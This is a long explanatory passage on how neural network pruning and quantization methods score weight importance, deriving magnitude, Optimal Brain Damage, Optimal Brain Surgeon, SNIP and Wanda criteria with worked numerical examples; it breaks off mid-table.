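# What pruning and quantization methods assume about which weights matter

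## Removing or rounding a weight, and what "important" can mean

Pruning and quantization shrink a trained neural network. Pruning removes some of the network's weights, the numbers set during training, by making them zero. Quantization keeps the weights but rounds them so that they can be stored in fewer bits. The gain is mostly in memory and speed. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, according to *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021). At four bits each, they would take up less than 90 gigabytes. Some weights can usually be removed or rounded with less harm than others, so most methods start by estimating how much each weight matters, but there is less agreement about what it should matter to.

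### Weights, layers and loss

Weights sit in matrices. A layer of the network multiplies its matrix by a vector, a list of input numbers, and passes the result on. Here is a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

output 1 = 0.34 × input 1 − 1.2 × input 2
output 2 = 0.05 × input 1 + 0.7 × input 2

With inputs of 2 and 1, the outputs are −0.52 and 0.8. Between such layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The numbers passing through the network are its activations, which, unlike the weights, change with every input.

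Deleting the weight 0.34 moves output 1 from −0.52 to −1.2. This shift of 0.68 is the weight times its input, so if input 1 had been zero, the deletion would have changed nothing. The effect of deleting a weight therefore depends on both its size and the data passing through it.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, averaged over many examples. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely options.

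Perplexities are comparable only when measured the same way. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model that can take in 1,024 tokens at once. Cutting the test text into separate chunks of that length gives a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the chunks, so that the model has more preceding text for most predictions, gives 16.44 with the same weights.

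### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the design as a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. An input step turns each token into a vector before the first block, and an output step after the final block turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. Each block adds to the vector without changing its length, which is 512 numbers in the original transformer.

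*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so an early layer's contribution stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer). The attention layer has several parallel heads, each of which moves information from one token's stream to another's. A head's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

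The MLP handles each token separately. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in simplified notation is

MLP(x) = W_down · σ(W_up · x)

The up-projection, W_up, expands the stream's vector x into a longer vector, which has 2,048 numbers in the original transformer. The nonlinear function σ acts on each number, and the down-projection, W_down, shortens the result to the stream's length. Each intermediate value is an MLP neuron. One row of the up-projection feeds it, and one column of the down-projection carries its value into the residual stream.

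### Deleting and rounding

Pruning can work at several scales. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023) note in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* that only structured pruning speeds a network up without special hardware or software, because it leaves an ordinary, smaller network. Semi-structured pruning is a compromise between the two. Its most common form, the 2:4 pattern, sets two weights to zero in every group of four neighbouring weights, and some Nvidia chips have circuitry for this pattern.

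At the same sparsity, or fraction of zeros, the choice can change how much memory a matrix needs. Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models*, calculated the memory for one matrix of OPT-2.7B, a language model from Meta, with half the weights removed. Removing whole heads halved the memory. The 2:4 pattern reduced it to 56% of the original. Removing scattered individual weights and storing the rest in a standard sparse format raised it to about 150%, because the computer must also store the position of every remaining weight.

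The pattern also limits which weights a method can delete, so whether a weight is kept depends partly on its neighbours. In the group 0.34, −1.2, 0.05, 0.7, a 2:4 rule that keeps the weights larger in magnitude deletes 0.34 and 0.05. In the group 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, the same rule keeps 0.05.

The constraint is tighter when removing whole structures. Removing a neuron means removing both its row of the up-projection and its column of the down-projection. If the MLP also has a gate matrix, as in the experiments of *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025), the neuron's row of that matrix must be removed too. Removing an attention head means cutting parts of four matrices. A whole layer can be removed without breaking the chain because the residual stream bypasses it. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) expresses this by setting the layer's output equal to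 its input.

Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value on a fixed grid. On a grid with step 0.1, the weight 0.34 becomes 0.3. In the small layer above, with input 1 equal to 2, this shifts output 1 by 0.08, whereas deleting the weight shifts it by 0.68. Fewer bits mean fewer grid points, and four bits allow 16, for example from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The weight −1.2 lies outside that range, so the engineer must either replace it with −0.8 or widen the step for every weight that shares the grid. With a step of 0.2, the grid reaches −1.6, but 0.34 becomes 0.4 and its error grows from 0.04 to 0.06.

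Deletion and rounding both raise the question of how much harm results from changing a given weight by a given amount. Deletion changes a weight by its full value, while rounding a weight within the grid's range changes it by at most half a grid step.

### Why methods score weights instead of testing them

The direct way to find out how much a part of a network matters would be to ablate it, which means setting it to zero and measuring the change in loss or behaviour. That change is the part's ablation effect. One ablation takes little compute, but testing each weight once in a model with 7 billion weights would take about 220 years at one second per test.

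Testing each weight individually would not settle which weights matter anyway, because weights interact. If two neurons do the same job, deleting one may not hurt performance, while deleting both hurts it a lot. An exact answer therefore requires testing sets of weights, and there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 weights from just 100. At a billion tests a second, that would take about three trillion years.

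In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined a weight's "saliency" as the change in the training objective when that weight is deleted. Their network had about 2,600 free parameters, and they judged it too laborious to measure saliency weight by weight. They also considered the search for the best set of weights to delete "practically insoluble" in general. Their method instead computes a quick estimate of each weight's saliency, sorts the weights by that estimate, deletes some of the lowest, and repeats if desired. Most later work follows the same outline. Some such ranking is necessary. When they deleted weights at random for comparison, the network did so badly that the curve would not fit on the same graph.

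An estimate of this kind that takes little compute is called an importance score, and the rule that produces it is a criterion. The simplest criterion is magnitude, the absolute size of the weight. Many others also use activations, so their scores depend on the calibration data, the small sample of text or images that is run through the network to collect them. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) raises the worry that a small calibration set may miss much of what a large language model has learned, in which case a weight that serves some missing subject would look unimportant.

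Scores that are usable for ranking weights within a matrix can also mislead when added up. Barker and colleagues used an optimiser to set how much to prune in each part of a model, minimising the total score of the deleted weights. Without limits, the optimiser concentrated severe cuts in a few places, and the quality of the model's language collapsed even though the total score was low. The researchers had to set a minimum share of weights to keep in each part.

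### Four things a weight can be important to

Researchers use "important" for at least four different relations, and a weight can stand high in one and low in another.

Le Cun and colleagues judged a weight's importance by its effect on the average loss, and anyone who judges a pruned language model by its perplexity uses much the same measure. The result still depends on which error is averaged. When they removed the second-to-last layer from a digit-reading network, its squared error rose tenfold on the training images and by 50% on new ones. The layer was therefore important by the measure the network was trained on, but removing it slightly reduced the share of new digits the network misclassified.

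Many methods for large language models measure how much a single layer's outputs change on the calibration data when some weights change. The squared difference is the layer reconstruction error. *ROSE* (2026) describes two widely used examples. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to reconstruct each layer's output, and Wanda scores weights by combining their size with the activations they receive. Working layer by layer saves a great deal of computation, but it leaves out what the rest of the network does with the output. A later layer may amplify an error, be unaffected by it, or erase it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove information that earlier layers had added to the residual stream.

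"Important" can also mean important for one task or behaviour. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned the small version of GPT-2 in several ways and tested it on unfinished sentences about two people. For example, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The intact model preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and had a perplexity of 11.5 on a set of simple stories. Removing 30% of its MLP neurons by a magnitude criterion raised perplexity to 74.6, and the model then preferred the right name only 17.7% of the time. Removing 30% of its attention heads at random raised perplexity further, to 140.1, but the model still preferred the right name 36.4% of the time.

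Both models are badly damaged, and the comparison uses only one random draw of heads, so it shows that the two measures can disagree but not how often they do. It also doesn't identify which neurons the name task needs. In describing their method, Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that they removed the neurons with the smallest weights, but in explaining the result, they write that they removed those with the largest.

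The last meaning comes from interpretability research, in which researchers try to work out how networks compute their outputs. Here a weight is important if it belongs to a mechanism that a person could describe. Researchers usually study circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out particular behaviours. Pruning can help find them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) pruned models down to the part responsible for a single task and then examined what was left.

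A weight can have a clear effect and still be hard to describe, since it may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single MLP weights to zero, recorded where in a text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They accepted a rule only if it held on new text. In two models trained to have mostly zero weights, about 15% and 10% of the sampled nonzero weights had an accepted rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights sampled in two ordinary, dense models. This is a modest standard, because a rule about *when* a weight matters need not explain what it computes.

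A hypothetical example compares the four. Someone ablates three weights, A, B and C, one at a time in a language model's down-projection and runs the model on a text of 10,000 tokens each time. At ten positions in the text, the correct next token is a drug dose unit, such as "mg".

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Activation it multiplies | 5 at the ten dose units, 0 elsewhere | 1 everywhere | 1 everywhere |
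| Mean squared change in the layer's output | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Rise in average loss | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rise in loss at the dose units | 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Short description of when it matters | "before the unit of a dose" | none | nothing to describe |

C has the largest effect on the layer's output but none on the loss, because a later layer cancels its contribution. B reduces average loss the most, by making every prediction slightly better. A is the smallest weight and has the least effect on the layer's output, and removing it would raise perplexity only from 12 to about 12.02. But at the ten tokens where A is active, removing it cuts the probability of the correct unit to roughly a seventh of its value, for example from 90% to 12%. A is also the only one of the three that a person could explain in a phrase. Pruning by magnitude would remove A first. Rounding to a grid with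 step 0.1 would also remove it, by turning its value of 0.04 into zero, and would leave B and C unchanged.

How common such weights are in real networks is an empirical question. The evidence comes from mathematical derivations of the scores, ablations of single parts, controlled comparisons of whole compressed models, audits of their behaviour, and inspection of their internal circuits and features.

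## Derivations of pruning scores from the loss

Le Cun and colleagues estimated a weight's saliency from derivatives of the loss at the network's current weights. Backpropagation computes the first derivatives for every weight in a single pass, so scoring a billion weights with them takes little more work than scoring one. The best-known pruning criteria all follow from the Taylor expansion of the loss and differ in which terms they leave out.

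### The loss as a parabola

Suppose someone plots the loss against one weight while holding all the others fixed. The slope of the curve at the weight's current value is the gradient, g, and the rate at which the slope changes is the curvature, h. Changing the weight by a small amount δ then changes the loss by about

gδ + ½hδ²

This is a second-order Taylor expansion. The term gδ follows the tangent to the curve, and ½hδ² bends that straight line into a parabola. Deleting a weight of value w means setting δ to −w, which gives

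−gw + ½hw²

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.4 and a curvature of 4. The gradient term for deleting it is −0.2, which alone would predict a lower loss. The curvature term is +0.5, so the two together predict a rise of 0.3. This prediction is exact if the loss is a quadratic function of the weight.

When several weights change at once they also interact, and the expansion becomes

ΔL ≈ Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j

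Here ΔL is the change in loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A diagonal entry H_ii is the curvature for weight i alone. An off-diagonal entry H_ij measures how much a change in weight j alters the slope for weight i. The Hessian of the small network that Le Cun and colleagues pruned had 6.5 million entries. A model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10^19, far too many to store, so every practical criterion drops most of the formula's terms.

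### Weight times gradient

Ignoring curvature leaves −gw, and the usual score is its absolute value:

score = |g × w|

The same idea works for parts of a network larger than a single weight. The survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2016 method by Molchanov and colleagues that scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. On any single input, this product equals the sum of g × w over the neuron's outgoing weights.

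Pruning by the absolute value of the score first removes the weights whose deletion is predicted to change the loss least in either direction, as Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019) point out in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*. Suppose the formula predicts that deleting weight P would lower the loss by 0.2 and deleting weight Q would raise it by 0.1. Pruning by the signed score removes P first, while pruning by the absolute score removes Q first. The absolute score is more cautious, since a predicted improvement may vanish once curvature is included, as it did in the example above.

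It also matters whether one takes the absolute value before or after averaging over texts. If deleting a weight would raise the loss by 1 on one text and lower it by 1 on another, the average change is 0 but the average absolute change is 1. By the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero for every weight, because otherwise further training would still lower the loss. A score built on the average gradient therefore barely distinguishes the weights. Gradients on individual texts don't have to be zero, so averaging their absolute values still separates the weights. The resulting score estimates how much deleting a weight would change the loss on individual texts, which may be a lot even when the average loss barely changes.

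### Optimal Brain Damage and magnitude

Optimal Brain Damage makes the opposite choice. It treats the trained network as sitting at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and keeps the curvature of each weight:

score_i = ½ H_ii w_i²

Le Cun and colleagues computed these curvatures in a backward pass that takes about as much computation as the gradient. On a single input, the curvature for a weight is the square of the activation it multiplies, times the curvature of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's total input. The score therefore reflects the size of both the weight and its input. If the curvature with respect to total input were the same for every unit, the ranking would depend only on weight size times typical input size, the combination Wanda uses.

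Magnitude pruning also assumes that the curvature H_ii is the same for every weight. Sorting by ½ H_ii w_i² is then the same as sorting by |w_i|.

An example with two weights shows how this assumption can lead to a larger increase in loss. Suppose w₁ is 1.0 with a curvature of 0.2, and w₂ is 0.5 with a curvature of 4. Magnitude pruning deletes w₂ because it is smaller, and the loss rises by ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage deletes w₁, and the loss rises by ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. Deleting w₁ raises the loss less, despite its size, because the loss is nearly flat in the direction of w₁.

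Many later methods replace the curvature with something easier to compute. Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*, describe one such variant, Fisher Pruning, which uses the average squared gradient over the training examples:

score_i = ½ w_i² × average of g_i²

Substituting the average squared gradient for the curvature makes the score half the average of (g × w)², so a method that starts from the curvature term ends up using only weight times gradient on individual examples. However, the average squared gradient matches the curvature only once training has converged.

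### Interactions and Optimal Brain Surgeon

At a minimum of a quadratic loss, deleting one weight increases the loss by exactly ½ H_ii w_i², regardless of the Hessian's other entries. When several weights are deleted, the increase also depends on the off-diagonal entries that link them. Optimal Brain Damage treats the Hessian as diagonal, so it estimates the increase from deleting a group of weights as the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone.

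Let w₁ be 1.0 and w₂ be 0.8, with this Hessian:

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0.9 |
| w₂ | 0.9 | 1 |

Deleting w₁ alone costs 0.5 and deleting w₂ alone costs 0.32, so the scores predict 0.82 for the pair. The true cost is

½ × (1.0² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.8) = 1.54

If w₂ is −0.8 instead, removing either weight alone raises the loss by the same amount as before, but the last term changes sign, so removing both raises it by only 0.10. A Hessian like this arises when two weights feed the same unit and their inputs rise and fall together. If the weights have the same sign, each can partly make up for the other's removal, and removing both raises the loss much more than removing either one. Weights with opposite signs make contributions that largely cancel, so removing both barely raises the loss.

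Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole matrix and also adjusts the surviving weights. It still assumes a zero gradient. For each candidate weight w_q, it looks for the set of changes δ that makes ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j as small as possible, on the condition that δ_q = −w_q. In matrix notation, the standard technique for such problems (a Lagrange multiplier, λ) gives

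Hδ + λe_q = 0

where e_q is a vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. Solving for δ and choosing λ to meet the condition gives the best adjustment and its cost:

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × H⁻¹e_q

score_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for weight q. If the Hessian is diagonal, that entry is 1/H_qq, removing weight q leaves the other weights unchanged, and the score is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

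In the example with w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 0.8, the diagonal entries of the inverse are both 1/0.19, or about 5.26. Deleting w₂ with compensation increases the loss by 0.64 / (2 × 5.26), about 0.06, compared with 0.32 without it. The compensation raises w₁ by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, to 1.72, which offsets most of the effect of deleting w₂.

These scores aren't additive either. The score for w₁ is about 0.095 and the two scores sum to about 0.16, but deleting both weights raises the loss by 1.54. Each score assumes that the other weight remains and can be adjusted to compensate. Hassibi and Stork's procedure handles this by deleting one weight, adjusting the rest and then computing new scores. After the other weight is deleted, w₁ grows to 1.72, and deleting it then raises the loss by another ½ × 1.72² = 1.48, for a total of 1.54.

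Hassibi and Stork state that, to second order, magnitude pruning does at least as much damage as Optimal Brain Damage, which does at least as much as Optimal Brain Surgeon. This follows from the formulas for a single deletion, but it can fail for two. Suppose a network has the pair 1.0 and −0.8 from before, plus two independent weights of 1.2, each with a curvature of 0.2. Optimal Brain Damage scores the new weights at 0.144 each, lower than the other two, and deletes them, which raises the loss by 0.288. Magnitude pruning deletes 1.0 and −0.8, which raises it by only 0.10. Magnitude pruning does better here by luck, since it doesn't take the interaction between the weights into account. But the example shows that even when the loss is exactly quadratic and the network is exactly at its minimum, a derivation for one deletion doesn't settle which criterion is best for many.

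In the original experiments, Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to remove. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still do the task, and retraining couldn't repair the other two. From other random starting points, the simpler criteria sometimes found the right weight. On three small logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork thought the pruned networks were simple enough for other methods to recover the logical rules behind the data. This is an early claim that pruning can make a network intelligible, though it was based on very small networks.

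The method does not scale because the inverse Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. Hassibi and Stork built up the inverse one training example at a time, which avoids inverting the matrix directly but does not make the inverse any smaller. SparseGPT avoids computing the full inverse by applying a similar calculation to one layer at a time.

### Scoring a network before it is trained

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, prune networks whose weights are still random, so that training itself becomes cheaper. They multiply each weight w_j by a mask c_j, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent. Instead of testing every mask at 0, SNIP lets the mask vary continuously and measures the slope of the loss at c_j = 1. By the chain rule, this slope is

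∂L/∂c_j = w_j × g_j

and the score is its share of the total:

score_j = |w_j g_j| / Σ_k |w_k g_k|

Dividing each score by the total makes the scores add up to 1 but doesn't change their ranking, so SNIP ranks weights by weight times gradient. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out the identity but instead uses the score to find circuits.

Lee and colleagues present the mask as a way to measure a connection's importance separately from its weight. Alizadeh, Tailor and colleagues (2022), in *Prospect Pruning*, also suggest that it approximates removal better than a small change to the weight would. The identity gives little support to either view, because the mask and weight calculations give the same number. Both extend the slope at the current weight in a straight line to a weight of zero. For the weight of 0.5 in the first example, the mask gives −0.2, but the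 true change is still +0.3.

The main difference is that Lee and colleagues prune before training. The gradients are large then, so the term that Optimal Brain Damage drops becomes the main one. But an untrained network's loss isn't worth preserving. Lee and colleagues instead argue for keeping connections that strongly affect the loss, in either direction, so that training can use them. This is a plausible guess about training, but it doesn't follow from the Taylor expansion.

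Alizadeh and colleagues object that SNIP ignores the training that follows pruning. Their method takes a few training steps, then measures how the resulting loss depends on the original masks. In their comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a ResNet-50 network with 95% of its weights removed reached 59.6% accuracy with their method, 57.2% with random deletion and 44.3% with SNIP.

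Gollini Navarrete and colleagues also prune before training, and they add curvature to the gradient term. Their score is printed as |gw + ½hw²|, with a plus sign where deletion requires a minus, so as printed it estimates the effect of doubling the weight. For the weight of 0.5 it gives 0.7, which is how much doubling would raise the loss, while deletion would raise it by 0.3. They still report that their best version matches or beats earlier methods for pruning before training, so a score can evidently work well without accurately estimating the quantity it was derived to estimate.

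### Rescaling a neuron

Suppose a ReLU unit, a neuron that turns a negative total into zero, has a single incoming weight a = 0.2 and a single outgoing weight b = 3. For an input x, it contributes 3 × max(0, 0.2x) to the next layer. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 gives 0.3 × max(0, 2x), which is the same number for every x, so the network's output doesn't change. But a rule that deletes every weight smaller than 0.25 removes a from the original network, so the neuron contributes nothing, and removes neither weight from the rescaled one.

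The rescaling doesn't change weight times gradient. A small change to a now has a tenth of its former effect on the loss, so the gradient is ten times smaller while the weight is ten times larger. In Optimal Brain Damage, the curvature falls by a factor of 100 and the squared weight rises by the same factor, so that score is unchanged too, as is the Optimal Brain Surgeon score. Lee and colleagues criticise both magnitude and Hessian scores for depending on the scale of the weights, but under this kind of rescaling the criticism applies only to magnitude.

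Gradient scores have a related weakness that follows from the same symmetry. Since the rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, the slope of the loss with respect to the scaling factor is zero, so g × w is the same for the incoming and outgoing weights. Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. For a ReLU unit with any number of connections, the sum of g × w over the incoming weights and bias equals the sum over the outgoing weights. In a simple fully connected network without biases, the total of g × w is the same for every layer.

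A layer with 100 times as many weights therefore has an average score 100 times lower. If all the network's weights are ranked together and the lowest-scoring ones are deleted, the largest layer loses the most and may disappear, after which no signal can pass through the network. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse and observed it with SNIP, whose scores are absolute values and so follow the law only approximately. A low score in such a ranking may reflect the size of the layer. Part of their remedy is to delete weights gradually and recompute the scores, because the remaining weights in a thinned layer then share the same total and have higher scores on average.

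The law also partly justifies using magnitude. When gradient descent takes very small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. A neuron that starts training with a and b equal therefore can't reach 2 and 0.3. The rescaled network is a valid counterexample, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights that unequal.

### Where the assumptions break

Each derivation proves that if the loss has the assumed shape, the score gives the increase in loss from deleting one weight, or at least ranks the weights correctly. It doesn't show how closely a real network meets this condition, or how large the error is when it doesn't.

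| Criterion | Score | Conditions for one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times gradient, SNIP | \|g_i w_i\| | No curvature |
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ H_ii w_i² | Zero gradient; constant curvature |
| Magnitude | \|w_i\| | Zero gradient; constant curvature, equal for all weights |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | w_i² / (2 [H⁻¹]_ii) | Zero gradient; constant curvature; adjustment of the other weights |

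**A converged network.** Engineers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to avoid overfitting. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to keep the gradient term. Pruning itself also moves a network away from its minimum. In the example with w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 0.8, deleting w₂ without compensation leaves a gradient of −0.72 on w₁. Optimal Brain Damage still scores w₁ at 0.5, but deleting it now raises the loss by 0.72 + 0.5 = 1.22. Adding the 0.32 increase from deleting w₂ gives the correct total, 1.54. Recomputing the gradient after deleting w₂ therefore accounts for the interaction that the diagonal Hessian misses.

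This probably explains much of what Laurent and colleagues found when they pruned image classifiers in 140 steps, recomputing the scores at each step but not retraining. On their smallest network, the loss rose by 2.02 when they scored weights by magnitude, 1.83 with Optimal Brain Damage, 1.17 with weight times gradient and 1.05 with gradient and curvature together. In a deeper network without residual connections, Optimal Brain Damage did about as well as the methods that kept the gradient, so leaving the gradient out doesn't always make the results much worse.

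Weight times gradient assumes that the gradient term dominates the change in loss, while Optimal Brain Damage assumes that this term is negligible. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2020), in *Composition of Saliency Metrics for Pruning with a Myopic Oracle*, note that both assumptions can't usually hold for the same network, and that which one fits better may change as pruning proceeds. Their method uses several criteria to choose candidates at each step, measures the loss after removing each candidate, and prunes the one whose removal raises the loss least.

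Scores derived from a Taylor expansion assume that pruning changes the weights only slightly, because the expansion is reliable only near its starting point. But deletion moves a weight to zero, and deleting millions of weights together makes the combined change very large, even if each weight is small. Pruning in many steps helps because each new expansion covers a smaller change. Laurent and colleagues also tried adding a penalty of ½λw² to each score, which discourages large changes. As λ grows, the penalty dominates the score and any criterion ends up ranking weights by magnitude. Magnitude pruning can therefore be seen as the most cautious choice, since it ignores what the expansion predicts and stays as close as possible to the region where the prediction would be reliable.

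A second-order formula assumes that the loss has constant curvature. If it did, the formula would be exact for a change of any size, but real networks contain abrupt bends, such as the one at zero in a ReLU unit. Suppose two inputs contribute 0.5 and −0.4 to a ReLU unit, which outputs 0.1. Deleting the weight behind the 0.5 brings the total to −0.4 and the output to zero, a drop of 0.1. The slope at the starting point predicts a drop of 0.5, because it doesn't account for the output staying at zero once the total falls below zero.

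Adding up separate scores works best when pruning removes only a few weights and those weights have unrelated functions. Le Cun and colleagues found that the summed scores matched the actual loss until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters. They attributed the divergence beyond that point to changes in curvature and interactions between weights. *Efficient Joint Optimization of Layer-Adaptive Weight Pruning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a Taylor expansion to estimate changes in a network's output, also reports errors that grow at high sparsity, for example above 50%.

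### What the loss leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the change in loss is useful only to the extent that the loss is the right thing to preserve. Someone who plans to retrain the pruned network cares about the result after retraining. In the experiments of Laurent and colleagues, the networks with the smallest rise in loss after pruning were often not the best ones after retraining. The rank correlation between the rise in loss and the final error was 0.67 on the smallest network, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but 0.27 and 0.20 on the two larger ones. On those two, a single pass through the training data erased the advantage in loss that the better criterion had given.

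Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *High-Fidelity Pruning for Large Language Models*, raise a different objection, which is that the usual loss for language models depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose a model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5 and "couch" 0.4, and the text continues with "sofa". If deleting a neuron moves the 0.4 from "couch" to "banana", the loss at that position doesn't change. The neuron's score there is zero, even though the model's predictions have become much worse.

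The objection is strongest when calibration data are scarce. With enough text, some writers will choose "couch", and the damage will then raise the average loss. Zhu and colleagues used about 43,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each, or about 44 million tokens, which should cover common alternatives well and rare ones poorly.

Their replacement for the loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

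entropy = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

Here p_j is the probability of token j. A neuron's score is the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the entropy, averaged over the calibration data. The score takes every token into account and needs no correct answer. But entropy doesn't depend on which tokens hold the probability. If "couch" and "settee" each have a probability of 0.2, shifting a little from one to the other leaves the entropy almost unchanged, so a neuron that only shifts probability between them would score close to zero. The derivation therefore doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that the method minimises the change in the whole distribution. In their tests, however, LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, averaged 59.0% on ten benchmarks after the method removed 20% of its parameters, compared with 58.2% for the closest rival method and 58.3% for the original model.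 Both pruned models had also been fine-tuned on instructions, so it's hard to attribute the result to the score alone.

A more direct measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and pruned models, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Zhu and colleagues reject a criterion of this kind because the divergence is at its minimum before pruning, so its gradient is zero and weight times gradient would give every neuron a score of zero.

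The divergence between a network's predictions before and after pruning has zero gradient at the starting weights, which rules out a first-order score, but its curvature is not zero. Laurent and colleagues show that Optimal Brain Damage already comes close to measuring this divergence. In practice, it uses the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian, which omits a term that is small when the network's errors are small. For a network that outputs probabilities, the second-order expansion with this matrix and no gradient term approximates the divergence. Read this way, the method takes every possible token into account and doesn't need a converged network, because the gradient of the divergence is zero whether or not the network has converged. Its score then estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions, including the wrong ones, rather than how much it would change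 the loss.

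## Derivations of pruning scores from the outputs of a layer

Scores derived from the loss need derivatives from the whole network, and the full Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to store. Many older methods also relied on retraining to recover lost accuracy. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) estimated that even AdaPrune, an efficient method that avoids full retraining, would need several hundred hours for a model with 175 billion weights. Magnitude pruning is fast enough, but it severely degraded the largest models even at low sparsity. Researchers therefore turned to the smaller problem of pruning one layer at a time while keeping its outputs close to the originals.

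### The Hessian of a layer's error

Let W be a layer's weight matrix and X its inputs on the calibration data, with one row per input and one column per token. If Ŵ is the pruned matrix, the layer reconstruction error is

E = ‖WX − ŴX‖²

which is the squared change in the outputs, added up over all outputs and tokens. Each row of W produces one output, so the rows can be treated separately. Changing the weights in one row by δ changes its output at token t by Σ_i δ_i x_it. Squaring this and summing over the tokens gives

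E_row = Σ_i Σ_j δ_i δ_j A_ij, where A_ij = Σ_t x_it x_jt

In matrix notation, A is XXᵀ. Its diagonal entry A_jj is the squared norm of input j (the sum of its squared values), and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two inputs vary together. The Hessian is 2A, but Frantar and Alistarh leave out the 2 because it doesn't affect the ranking.

The matrix A depends only on the layer's inputs, so computing it requires no gradients or labels, and it is the same for every row of weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, it has about 17 million entries, which fit easily in memory. The error is also exactly quadratic in the weights, and its gradient is zero at the original weights because the error is zero there. Optimal Brain Surgeon had to assume both properties for the loss, but they always hold for the layer error. The doubtful step is now the choice to minimise this error.

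### Wanda

Deleting a single weight w_j without adjusting the others means setting δ_j to −w_j, which costs w_j² A_jj. The square root of this cost is

score_j = |w_j| × ‖x_j‖

where ‖x_j‖ is the norm of input j. This is the Wanda score, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. They show that it also follows from SparseGPT's score, w_j² / [A⁻¹]_jj. If A is diagonal, [A⁻¹]_jj equals 1/A_jj and SparseGPT's score becomes the square of Wanda's. Wanda is thus exact for one deletion without compensation. For several deletions it ignores interactions, as Optimal Brain Damage does for the loss.

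Suppose two weights, 0.5 and 0.1, feed the same output, and one of them has to go.

| | Input norms | Wanda scores | Wanda deletes | Magnitude deletes |
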